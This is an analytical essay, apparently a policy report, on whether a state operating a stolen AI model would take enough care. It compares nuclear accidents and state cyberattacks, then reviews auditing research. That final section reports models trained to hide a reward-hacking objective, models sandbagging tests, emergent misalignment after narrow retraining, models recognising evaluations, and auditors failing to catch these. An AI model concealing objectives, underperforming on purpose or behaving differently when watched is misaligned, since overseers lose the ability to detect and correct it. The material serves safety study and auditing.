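GAO's report also shows that the organisation was much less careful with chemical waste than with its reactors. One laboratory estimated that it had buried about 90 cubic feet of chemical waste a year at a nearby landfill before 1978. At another, groundwater contained a solvent at levels above drinking water standards, although nobody in the area drank the groundwater. Many American factories were no more careful at the time. Still, the economics of externalities would predict this difference, because a reactor accident would harm the programme's own people first, while buried solvent would mostly affect the neighbours, and much later.

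The programme also had time to become good at its job. It tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the submarine *Seawolf*, settled on water-cooled designs, and refined them for decades with the same main contractors. By 2003 it had 5,400 reactor-years of experience. A thief that kept switching to newer AI models would gain little such experience with any of them.

### Soviet submarines

Soviet submariners also slept beside their reactors, so they had a personal stake in avoiding accidents. In July 1961 the reactor cooling system of the missile submarine K-19 failed in the North Atlantic. Its designers had not provided a backup, so sailors went into the reactor compartment and welded one together from spare parts. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1968 a reactor failed on K-27, an experimental submarine that used liquid metal as a coolant, and nine of its crew died.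 In August 1985 workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok raised the reactor lid too far, and the control rods came up with it. The reactor started and exploded, killing ten men. A very similar mistake had started a reactor on the submarine K-11 during refuelling twenty years earlier.

A crew's fear for its own life therefore does not explain why the American reactors were safer, since Soviet crews had the same fear. The sailors on K-19 had more at stake than anyone, but they had no say over whether the submarine got a backup cooling system or when it went to sea. People ashore made those decisions, and they were in a hurry to match the American missile submarines. The Soviet state also kept reactor accidents secret, even from many of its own specialists, so one shipyard could easily repeat another's mistake.

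The two navies also differed in other ways. American industry was richer and had better quality control, and the Soviet navy tried more types of reactor. A comparison of two fleets cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effects of outside review.

### An error that nobody knew to look for

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was about 15 megatons.

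The bomb's fuel combined deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with two forms of lithium. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses easily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing tritium and freeing another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more usable fuel than its designers had counted on, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

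Radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, and the Navy took at least two days to evacuate them. Ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. The boat's radio operator died that September. The fallout also endangered the programme's own people. The team that fired the bomb had to shelter in a bunker about twenty miles away, and American servicemen at a weather station on another atoll received substantial doses.

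Physicists at Los Alamos correctly concluded that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. Less than nine years later, the same laboratory designed Castle Bravo and got its calculation wrong. Its staff were brilliant and had strong reasons to be right both times, so motive does not explain the difference. In the worked example on economic theory, the designers' underestimate of the risk corresponds to a high k, which even a very large stake may not offset.

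Greater caution could still have helped. A planner who suspected that the physics was not fully understood could have cleared a much larger area or waited for better winds, without knowing anything about lithium-7. The Americans greatly enlarged the danger zone for later tests. It is less clear that outside reviewers would have found the error beforehand, because the laboratory already employed many of the leading experts.

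After the accident, Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the fishing boat and published their results. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used them to work out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting uranium, a closely guarded part of the design. This supports the idea that exposure harms a secret programme, although fear of exposure had not prevented the accident.

### Warnings before Chernobyl

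Engineers in the Soviet nuclear programme knew about a dangerous fault and did not repair it in time. The fullest account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's advisers revised their earlier conclusions and reprinted the findings of a Soviet commission that had examined the design records.

The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, had two faults that made each other worse. Under some conditions, steam bubbles in its cooling water raised its power, which produced more steam. Its shutdown system could also raise the power for a few seconds. Operators shut the reactor down by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, but each rod had a length of graphite below it and a column of water below that. When a fully raised rod began to move down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the reactor. Water absorbs more neutrons than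 graphite, so the power there rose at first.

In November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. According to the later Soviet commission, a ministry panel understood that the design was at fault, but nobody told the people running the other RBMK plants. Those plants received a new rule without the reason for it. Operators had to shut down the reactor if its reserve of control rods fell below the equivalent of 15. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. Shortly before the explosion there in 1986, the reserve was down to about 8.

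Engineers measured the fault in the shutdown system in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and also found it at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The institute that supervised the project's science called the effect extremely dangerous and described how an emergency shutdown at reduced power could trigger it. The chief designer informed the other plants and said that design changes would follow, but he made none. The plants did not adopt the interim precautions he recommended either. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

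That same December, Unit 4 went into service before its staff had done a safety test that they should have completed before the reactor supplied any power to the grid. The test was meant to check that the turbine, as it slowed down, could drive the cooling pumps for a short time if the plant lost outside power. An earlier trial on Unit 3 had shown that the electricity faded too soon. The staff tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985, and they were making another attempt on 26 April 1986 when the reactor exploded.

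Until 1984, the Soviet Union's nominal nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the Chernobyl reactor's design. The IAEA advisers concluded that the regulatory system could not withstand pressure for production. They also judged that an independent review would "surely" have brought the design faults to light. That is probably true, but Soviet engineers had already found the most important faults. Nobody outside the ministry could keep the reactors shut until the designers fixed them. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the designers announced the main repairs, several of which colleagues had proposed years before.

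The disaster is hard to reconcile with the claim that self-interest is enough. The worst contamination was on Soviet territory and the Soviet state paid for most of the damage, so in the economic model's terms it bore a large share of the harm. Officials received accurate warnings, but they thought the disaster would never happen and so did not expect to pay for it, whereas repairs would have cost them money and production immediately.

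External scrutiny had mixed success after the Chernobyl accident. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken the rules. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible, but they had to rely on what the Soviet side gave them. Other analysts could not reproduce the explosion from the published figures, and some suggested that the control rods had added power. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect the following year.

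### A missile defence system with a known fault

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery nearby should have tried to shoot it down but never fired.

Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, a fraction that binary arithmetic cannot represent exactly. The error was tiny, but it grew for as long as the computer ran without a restart, which would have reset the clock. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

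Israel, which also used the Patriot, had reported a loss of accuracy two weeks earlier, and programmers had written a correction. It arrived at Dhahran the day after the attack. As Ding explains, the specialists had not prioritized the correction because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without a restart. The crews did not know that running it that long was a problem.

Horowitz's argument that armed forces want their systems to work is strongest in a case like this. The army was at war, the victims were its own soldiers, and the remedy was easy. The system still failed, because the soldiers were unaware of the fault and the people who understood it did not know how soldiers used the system.

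Ding uses the case to criticise both theories of accidents. He argues that it was not a "normal" accident, since specialists understood the cause, and that a better culture in the army would not have prevented it, because the problem was the distance between the army and its software contractor. This second point seems too strong, since a good safety culture improves decisions about how urgently to send out a correction and how clearly to warn users. But Ding is persuasive that many dangers enter a system long before it reaches the battlefield. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70% to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage.

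An operator that steals a model has even less contact with its developer than the army had with the designers of its system in 1991. It cannot tell the developer how its analysts use the model, and the developer will not send it corrections.

### The cases that history leaves out

Chernobyl and Castle Bravo are famous because they went wrong, and few people write books about secret laboratories that had no accidents. The cases people know about therefore differ systematically from the rest, and this selection bias makes secret programmes look more dangerous than they are.

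Successful concealment can make a state programme look safer than it was. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area, which the Soviet government did not admit for about three decades. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory belonged to a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to have, so its position resembled that of a secret AI operator. Officials blamed infected meat, and many foreign scientists found this plausible until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Historians know about these accidents because the Soviet Union collapsed, and they may not know about accidents that were better hidden or that happened in states that did not collapse.

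Suppose ten in a hundred secret programmes had a disaster, and five of those disasters became public. A reader of popular history who knew only about those five and perhaps two celebrated successes would think that most secret programmes end badly. An official who counted five disasters in a hundred programmes would be much closer to the truth, but would still miss half of the disasters. Since nobody knows the real numbers, the famous cases can show that self-checking has failed even when the operator had a great deal to lose, but not how often it fails.

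### When outsiders entered the American weapons plants

One way to reduce the bias is to examine a whole group of secret facilities after outsiders gain access, whether or not anything famous happened there. The American plants that made material and parts for nuclear weapons are such a group. For about four decades the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors, eventually the Department of Energy, owned the plants, hired companies to run them, set production targets and checked their safety. The civilian nuclear regulator had no authority over the plants.

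Worried by the Chernobyl accident, the US Department of Energy asked the National Academy of Sciences to review its large reactors. In 1987 the academy's panel found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems. The panel also doubted that emergency cooling would be adequate at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, and the department reduced their power. In 1988 congressional committees released a contractor's memorandum listing thirty significant incidents at Savannah River over several decades. Senior officials in Washington said they had never heard of the incidents, while the contractor said it had informed the government.

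In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to provide independent oversight. The president appoints its members, and its staff have security clearances. It cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but it can publish recommendations that the secretary of energy must answer. In 1990 the board pressed the Department of Energy to deal with plutonium that had built up in the ventilation ducts at Rocky Flats, a bomb factory near Denver. The total later came to about 28 kilograms, enough for several bombs. The board also called for better monitoring of waste tanks containing potentially explosive chemicals at Hanford, in Washington State. In 1994 it warned that plants across the country had left plutonium and other dangerous materials in tanks, pipes and containers not meant for long-term storage.

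The weapons plants and the naval reactors were both secret programmes under the Department of Energy (DOE), and neither needed a civilian licence. Yet when GAO testified to Congress about Naval Reactors in 1991, its witness said that, after many appearances to discuss the department's problems, it was a pleasure to describe "a positive program in DOE".

Differences in who bore the harm probably explain part of the contrast. Unlike the Navy, the companies that ran the weapons plants had a government promise to cover their liability for nuclear accidents. Much of the contamination spread slowly into soil and groundwater, leaving the problem to neighbours and later taxpayers, who face a clean-up bill of hundreds of billions of dollars. The organisations also differed in expertise. Naval Reactors had engineers at headquarters who understood the work as well as its contractors did, whereas the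 academy's panel found that the department had too little expertise to challenge the companies running its plants.

The safety board is also evidence that a secret programme can have some external scrutiny. Its staff inspect secret plants and read classified documents, and the department neither chooses nor commands them. A government could set up a similar board for a stolen AI model, but a legislature can impose one only on a programme it knows about. Congress knew that the American plants existed, and local newspapers and residents were pressing it to act, when it imposed the board on a department that had checked itself for years.

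## State cyber operations and their foreign victims

Accidents in secret nuclear and weapons programmes mostly hurt the state's own people, although Castle Bravo also had foreign victims. State hacking units work in secret and mostly endanger foreigners, so they are the closest precedent for a state that runs a stolen AI model. Their software can cross borders in minutes, and two of them used a tool stolen from another state's intelligence agency. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike malicious software, can act in ways that nobody programmed. Its operator can also usually switch off the computers it runs on, whereas malicious software often cannot be recalled.

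### One stolen tool, two attacks

According to a *New York Times* report that Pulse Uganda republished, analysts at the US National Security Agency spent almost a year finding a flaw in Microsoft's software and writing code to exploit it. The tool, EternalBlue, at first crashed so many computers that the analysts nicknamed it EternalBluescreen. The agency made the tool reliable, and had good reason to, because a crash could alert the target. Horowitz expects this sort of care from people who want their systems to work.

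The agency was less careful about what would happen if it lost the tool. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that it told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen EternalBlue. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft compared the loss to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military.

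On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using the same flaw to copy itself from computer to computer, locking the files on each one and demanding a ransom. At a White House (2017) briefing that December, Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, attributed the attack to North Korea and said it had disabled hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. American prosecutors later put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly billions. When a reporter asked how much the National Security Agency was to blame, Bossert answered, "not at all".

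The best-documented harm was in England. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the country's hospitals and other health services. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million, as Computer Weekly reports, but Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* notes that this figure assumes the attack disrupted 1% of all services. Some of the blame lies with the victims. Microsoft's fix had been available for two months, and before the attack a national body had assessed security at 88 trusts and passed none, though it had no power to make them improve.

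NotPetya followed on 27 June. The American and British governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. It first spread through an update to an accounting program that companies use to file Ukrainian taxes, then moved through their networks using EternalBlue and other methods. EuRepoC (2023), a database of cyber incidents, records that it disrupted banks, power companies, airports and the metro in Ukraine, then hit hundreds of organisations worldwide. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). A two-hospital health system in Pennsylvania lost the use of its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week. A White House statement put the total damage in the billions, and a common estimate is $10 billion.

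### Whether anyone had tested WannaCry

WannaCry contained a stop mechanism that almost anyone could trigger. Each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and did not lock the computer if it got an answer. On the first evening, an outsider who happened to be reading the code, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins, registered the address, and the attack stopped locking computers.

The attackers also could not tell who had paid. Competent criminals give each victim a separate Bitcoin address, but SecurityWeek reports that a bug made WannaCry use the same three addresses for everyone. Once victims learned that paying did not restore their files, most stopped paying. The attackers collected about $140,000.

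Jake Williams, a malware analyst quoted in Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, concluded from such mistakes that the program was an unfinished version that had escaped from a test machine. He was "100 percent sure" that nobody had meant to release it. IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'* reports that analysts at the security company Recorded Future also suspected a failed targeted attack. If they are right, WannaCry is the closest recorded parallel to an accident with a stolen AI model, because a secret state team lost control of a stolen capability and shut down hospitals on the other side of the world.

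Other analysts were less sure. McAfee's *Is WannaCry Really Ransomware?* describes careful work elsewhere in the code and doubts that people this capable would overlook such basic errors. It suggests that the attack might have been a test or a deliberate disruption. Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry* suggests that the strange web address was a failed attempt to hide from analysts, in which case it was never a safety device. Bossert called the attack careless, but he also said that North Korea meant to cause havoc and that the ransom was a side benefit.

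Those two statements are compatible if North Korea wanted havoc and did not mind where it happened. Bossert said that the attack hit China and Russia badly. A government that had thought about the victims would probably have spared China, North Korea's main trading partner. So either the release was an accident, or the people who ordered it cared little about harming even a friendly country. North Korea had little to fear from its own program because it has few computers on the open internet.

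### What NotPetya cost Russia

NotPetya provides much less evidence about testing. The GRU built it to destroy data and disguised it with a ransom demand. In Ukraine it worked as intended, so only its spread beyond Ukraine could count as an accident. Companies that pay taxes in Ukraine often have offices elsewhere on the same network, and a self-copying program was likely to reach them. The GRU may have overlooked this risk or knowingly accepted it.

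*The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of Russian operations against Ukraine, suggests why a state might go ahead with a risky cyber operation. He argues that speed, intensity of effects and control work against each other, so an attacker that wants a large effect quickly tends to lose control. In the economic model, control is a kind of care, and taking more of it makes the attack slower or weaker. Healey (2022) disputes Maschmeyer's further conclusion that these trade-offs limit the usefulness of cyber operations, but the loss of control harms foreign victims whether or not the attack was useful.

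NotPetya also did damage in Russia, where it hit Rosneft, the country's biggest oil producer, and Sberbank, one of its most prominent banks, along with the lender Home Credit and a company called Invitro. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, estimates the Russian losses at $245 million. He starts from Maersk and the American drug company Merck, whose losses after insurance came to between 0.65% and 1% of a year's revenue. At the same rates, Rosneft and Sberbank would have lost at least $880 million. But neither had to interrupt its main business, so he takes a fifth of that figure and adds a proportionate amount for the smaller victims. He admits the choice of a fifth is arbitrary.

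On these figures Russia bore about 2.5% of the $10 billion. If Johansmeyer's estimate of Russia's losses is three times too low, the share is still only about 7%. The total is also uncertain. He could trace only $4.9 billion of losses, and if that were the total, Russia's share would be about 5%. In the worked example from economic theory, an operator that bears a tenth of the harm or less spends nothing on care. Nobody knows how spending on care actually varies with the share of harm borne for malicious software, but a state with such a small share has little selfish reason to limit the spread, and the officers who released NotPetya did not personally pay for Rosneft's losses.

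Johansmeyer himself concludes that governments may worry too much about cyber operations that spill over, because the world absorbed the damage easily and Russia's share was too small to change its strategy. He also finds that such disasters are rare. Only three of the 24 major cyber catastrophes he counts since 1998 were offensive operations that caused losses of $800 million or more, including WannaCry and NotPetya. States run far more operations than that, and many presumably do no noticeable harm to bystanders.

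### When hackers held back

Some of that good record comes from states that spared foreigners for selfish reasons. In 2020 hackers hid a back door in an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. About 18,000 organisations received the update. The United States later attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Alperovitch and Ward (2021) report in *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?* that the hackers sent 99% of their potential victims a command that permanently shut off the hackers' own access. By some estimates they kept using the remaining networks for nearly nine months.

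Alperovitch and Ward doubt that the SVR acted out of kindness. Exploiting fewer networks made it less likely that somebody would notice, and access to a few valuable targets was worth more to the SVR than access to thousands of ordinary ones. This is probably the best evidence from cyber operations that self-interest can protect strangers, since no inspector or court made the SVR give up that access. Differences between political systems cannot explain the contrast with NotPetya, because the agencies behind the two operations served the same government.

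In early 2021 other hackers used four previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email, to break into selected servers. The United States and its allies later linked the hackers to China's Ministry of State Security. According to Alperovitch and Ward, the hackers learned in late February that Microsoft would fix the flaws at the start of March, so they searched almost the entire internet for vulnerable servers and broke into all of them before the fix arrived. The back doors they left on tens of thousands of networks were often so poorly protected that criminals could use them too, and Microsoft's fix did not remove them. Alperovitch and Ward wrote within days of the attacks, so their account of what the hackers knew is provisional.

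By that account, secrecy protected the server owners only while the hackers expected to need it. Once the hackers knew the flaws would soon be useless, they gained very little by staying quiet, and each additional server was worth having. An AI operator faces a similar choice if it expects the developer to announce the theft next week, or if its stolen model will soon be out of date and it sees more value in using the model heavily now than in keeping it hidden.

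### What the attackers paid

The American government took about seven months to attribute WannaCry publicly and nearly eight to attribute NotPetya. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced in 2018 that the government had charged one programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and imposed sanctions on him and the company he worked for. Two years later the government charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Such charges restrict where the accused can travel but have little effect on the state that employs them. Bossert conceded that the United States had already used almost every means of pressure on North Korea short of starving its people. An isolated state therefore has less to lose from exposure than one with trade and diplomatic relations to protect.

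The hacking continued, and Microsoft and Facebook were still disrupting North Korean operations in December 2017. *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) describes an indictment that covers attacks by the same unit until at least October 2019, well over a year after Washington and London had named Russia. In April 2018, for instance, the unit sent deceptive emails to the laboratories and officials investigating the nerve agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in England.

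None of the later operations in the indictment spread around the world as NotPetya had. The unit might have learned to control its software, or it might have had no use for a self-copying program against a Georgian broadcaster or a team of investigators. Russia still harmed bystanders, however. According to the European Union, Britain and the United States, it disabled satellite modems across Europe in February 2022, at the start of its invasion of Ukraine, and thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection.

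*Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) accepts that states will go on hacking and asks them to limit the harm to societies. According to DGAP's summary, its proposals include technical safeguards against collateral damage and reciprocal agreements with China and Russia. The SVR used such a safeguard in the SolarWinds operation without an agreement, because it served the SVR's own purpose. An agreement would matter more for an attack like NotPetya, where limiting the spread would mainly have helped people other than the attacker.

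### Hiding the act and hiding the culprit

Maschmeyer separates clandestine operations, in which a state hides what it is doing, from covert ones, in which it hides only that it is responsible. This distinction largely explains when secrecy protects foreigners. The SolarWinds operation was clandestine, and visible damage to any victim could have ended it, so the SVR had a reason to avoid damaging even organisations it cared nothing about. NotPetya was covert. Everyone was bound to notice it, and Russia only had to deny involvement. Losses at a Danish shipping company did not make the denial harder, and losses in Russia made it easier, because the government could present itself as another victim.

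A state with a stolen AI model would want to hide that it has the model, but it might still use it for espionage or sabotage. If its analysts use the model to read intercepted messages for years, they have much the same reasons for care as the SVR had. If its hackers use the model for sabotage, they want visible effects and will mainly try to avoid leaving traces that identify the model. Such traces would also be the state's main concern if the model accidentally broke into a foreign network that nobody told it to attack. If the victims took the break-in for ordinary hacking, the theft would stay secret, however much damage they suffered.

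Secret operators can also leave strangers exposed to dangers that do not threaten the operation. The National Security Agency made its EternalBlue exploit reliable so that targets would not notice it. While the agency kept the flaw it exploited secret, hospitals in other countries had no fix to install.

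## Experiments on AI models: what an operator's own testers miss

A state's testers could miss a dangerous fault in a stolen AI model even if the state has every reason to test it, allows enough time and wants to hear the results. Researchers run auditing games to measure how often this happens. One team trains a fault into a model, and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers planted the fault, they can check the second team's answer, which nobody can do with an ordinary model.

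### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, so they sometimes give high scores to answers that are no better for the user. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these biases, for instance by recommending bottled water too often, and then trained it not to reveal its objective.

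Four teams investigated the model. The three that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity, and tried unusual prompts, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The fourth team, which had no training data and could only converse with the model, did not find the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

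A thief would be somewhere in between, with the weights but perhaps without the data. No team in the game had that combination, so the result does not show whether the weights alone would have been enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* treats the two as separate kinds of access. The weights let an auditor study the model's inner workings and retrain it, while the training data, documentation and internal test results help the auditor decide what to look for. An intelligence service that copied all of these would start with about the same access as the three successful teams.

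Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and reading its internal activity. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents needed both the data search and the tools for reading internal activity to win. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing them.

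### Weights without the training data

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, which came closer to a thief's situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran it with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The testers had the models themselves but did not know how the other team had trained them.

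After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified one of the five models correctly. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, recounts that they flagged all three sound models and cleared one of the sandbaggers, which their report called "the only model that should be deployed". In a second phase, with another 80 hours and the ability to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would have on average.

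In the same experiment, training a sandbagging model on one correct example of a task always brought out its full ability at that task. Anyone with the model's weights can do this, including a secret operator. But training on other tasks did not work, so the method only helps with tasks the operator thinks of checking. It also measures only the model's ability, and an operator worried about accidents needs to know how the model will behave.

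*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test bed of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time with the best additional tool. The scoring was generous because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

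Some newer tools do better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an investigator succeeded 83% to 91% of the time with a method that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest, compared with 42% to 44% without it. The test covered only the half of the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and these are easier to audit than models that learned from examples. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that brings out hidden behaviours by lightly retraining a model, without needing to know what triggers them, though so far only in controlled settings. Both methods require the model's weights, so a thief who had stolen the weights could use either method.

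A tool that works for the developer may work less well for a thief. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of one model, each with known behaviours, and used them to train an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. On AuditBench, an investigator using the add-on succeeded 59% of the time. In a smaller test of two behaviours, models with the add-on described a behaviour in 22% to 26% of their answers if they had acquired it after the starting point, but in only 8% to 10% if the starting model already had it. A developer can use an earlier version of its model as the starting point and look for what has changed since, but a thief with a single file has to start from the suspect model.

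Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a replica of the model from the Anthropic game. With the add-on, the replica admitted to 16 of its 52 planted habits over 100 questions, compared with two without it. It never said it was trying to please a reward model. A team that found those 16 habits could correct each one without removing the objective behind them.

### What retraining can do to a stolen model

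A thief is likely to retrain the model, either to remove its guardrails or to teach it a specialised job. A state hacking unit, for example, has obvious reasons to train a model on insecure code. But retraining can have unintended effects. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

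*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Before 2025, then, even a careful internal team would have had little reason to ask a model about world domination after teaching it to write bad code. Now that the discovery is public, a secret operator can test for the effect.

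Several explanations have followed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports patterns of activity inside models that correspond to unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona", made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces such patterns to stories about villains in the web text that models learn from.

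Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each question was to the harmful training examples. The retrained model tended to give more harmful answers to more similar questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same examples in a different format, such as code instead of advice, roughly halved the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also finds the effect sensitive to superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still contested.

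In some ways a thief is well placed to deal with this fault. It chooses the retraining data and has the model from before the retraining, so it could use Li and colleagues' method to predict which questions will go wrong. The remedy can also require little data. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. But Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies only hide the misalignment, so that the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

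The standard tests also miss a lot. Domingues and colleagues retrained eight models on 13 datasets and compared the eight questions most researchers use with a much broader test. After training on insecure code, the models' average score on the eight questions was zero, suggesting that nothing had changed. On the broader test, their rate of discrimination rose 18% of the way from its original level to the worst possible one. An operator that copied the usual questions from a published paper would have missed this increase.

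The two newest models in that study changed least, and one barely changed at all. Newer models may be more robust, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their retraining method reached only part of the network in the model that barely changed. A thief who removes the guardrails first may face a larger risk. When Wang and colleagues retrained models by rewarding bad answers, versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned than versions with it. They saw no difference when they retrained the models on written examples.

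### Faults that outsiders found

Outsiders find faults in AI models even though developers have the training records, large test teams and a commercial reason to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it had expected to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test designed to catch invented facts. Each company probably knew some of this already, so the exchange is only modest evidence that outsiders see what insiders miss.

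In September 2025, OpenAI announced that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could take over a session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick that misled the AI model. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws were partly in the software around the model. A secret operator would have to write such software itself, and no outside tester would see it.

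Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that internal testers miss some failures because they look for those they can imagine from their own position. Most testers are adults with technical training, so they may not notice how a chatbot could mislead a child. The argument applies only partly to a secret operator whose analysts are the model's only users, since those analysts know their own work. It applies better to a model that reaches a foreign hospital's network, because nobody on the team has run that hospital.

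In July 2026 Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, called for third parties to assess the training process as well as the finished model. An operator that stole its model cannot observe any training that finished before the theft.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because a model whose training rewarded good behaviour mostly in test-like situations may behave better in those situations than elsewhere. Test scenarios often look artificial, with tidy problems and obvious temptations. In March 2025 Apollo Research reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

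In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, an auditing model invents a situation and plays the user and the computer system, the model under test responds, and a third model grades the conversation. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared such conversations with real use. In tests for cheating on programming tasks, the conversations' realism score averaged only 4.6%. The score would presumably be about 50% if nobody could tell them from real use. Giving the auditing model real instructions, tools and code raised the score to 32.8%.

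The tested models did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a test can give a useful answer even when it is obviously a test. But even the improved audits were fairly easy to tell from real use, so the result does not show how the models would behave if they had no clues that they were being tested.

A secret operator has an advantage in testing because it could replay records of its own analysts' work, and these tests would look just like normal use. The records help less with situations that have not occurred yet, such as the model's first access to a foreign power grid. For those, the operator has to invent a scenario, as everyone else does.

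### Published research, open tools and AI auditors

A secret operator can read nearly all published safety research. If someone had stolen GPT-4o in 2024, they would have learned about emergent misalignment in 2025 along with everyone else, without revealing that they had the model.

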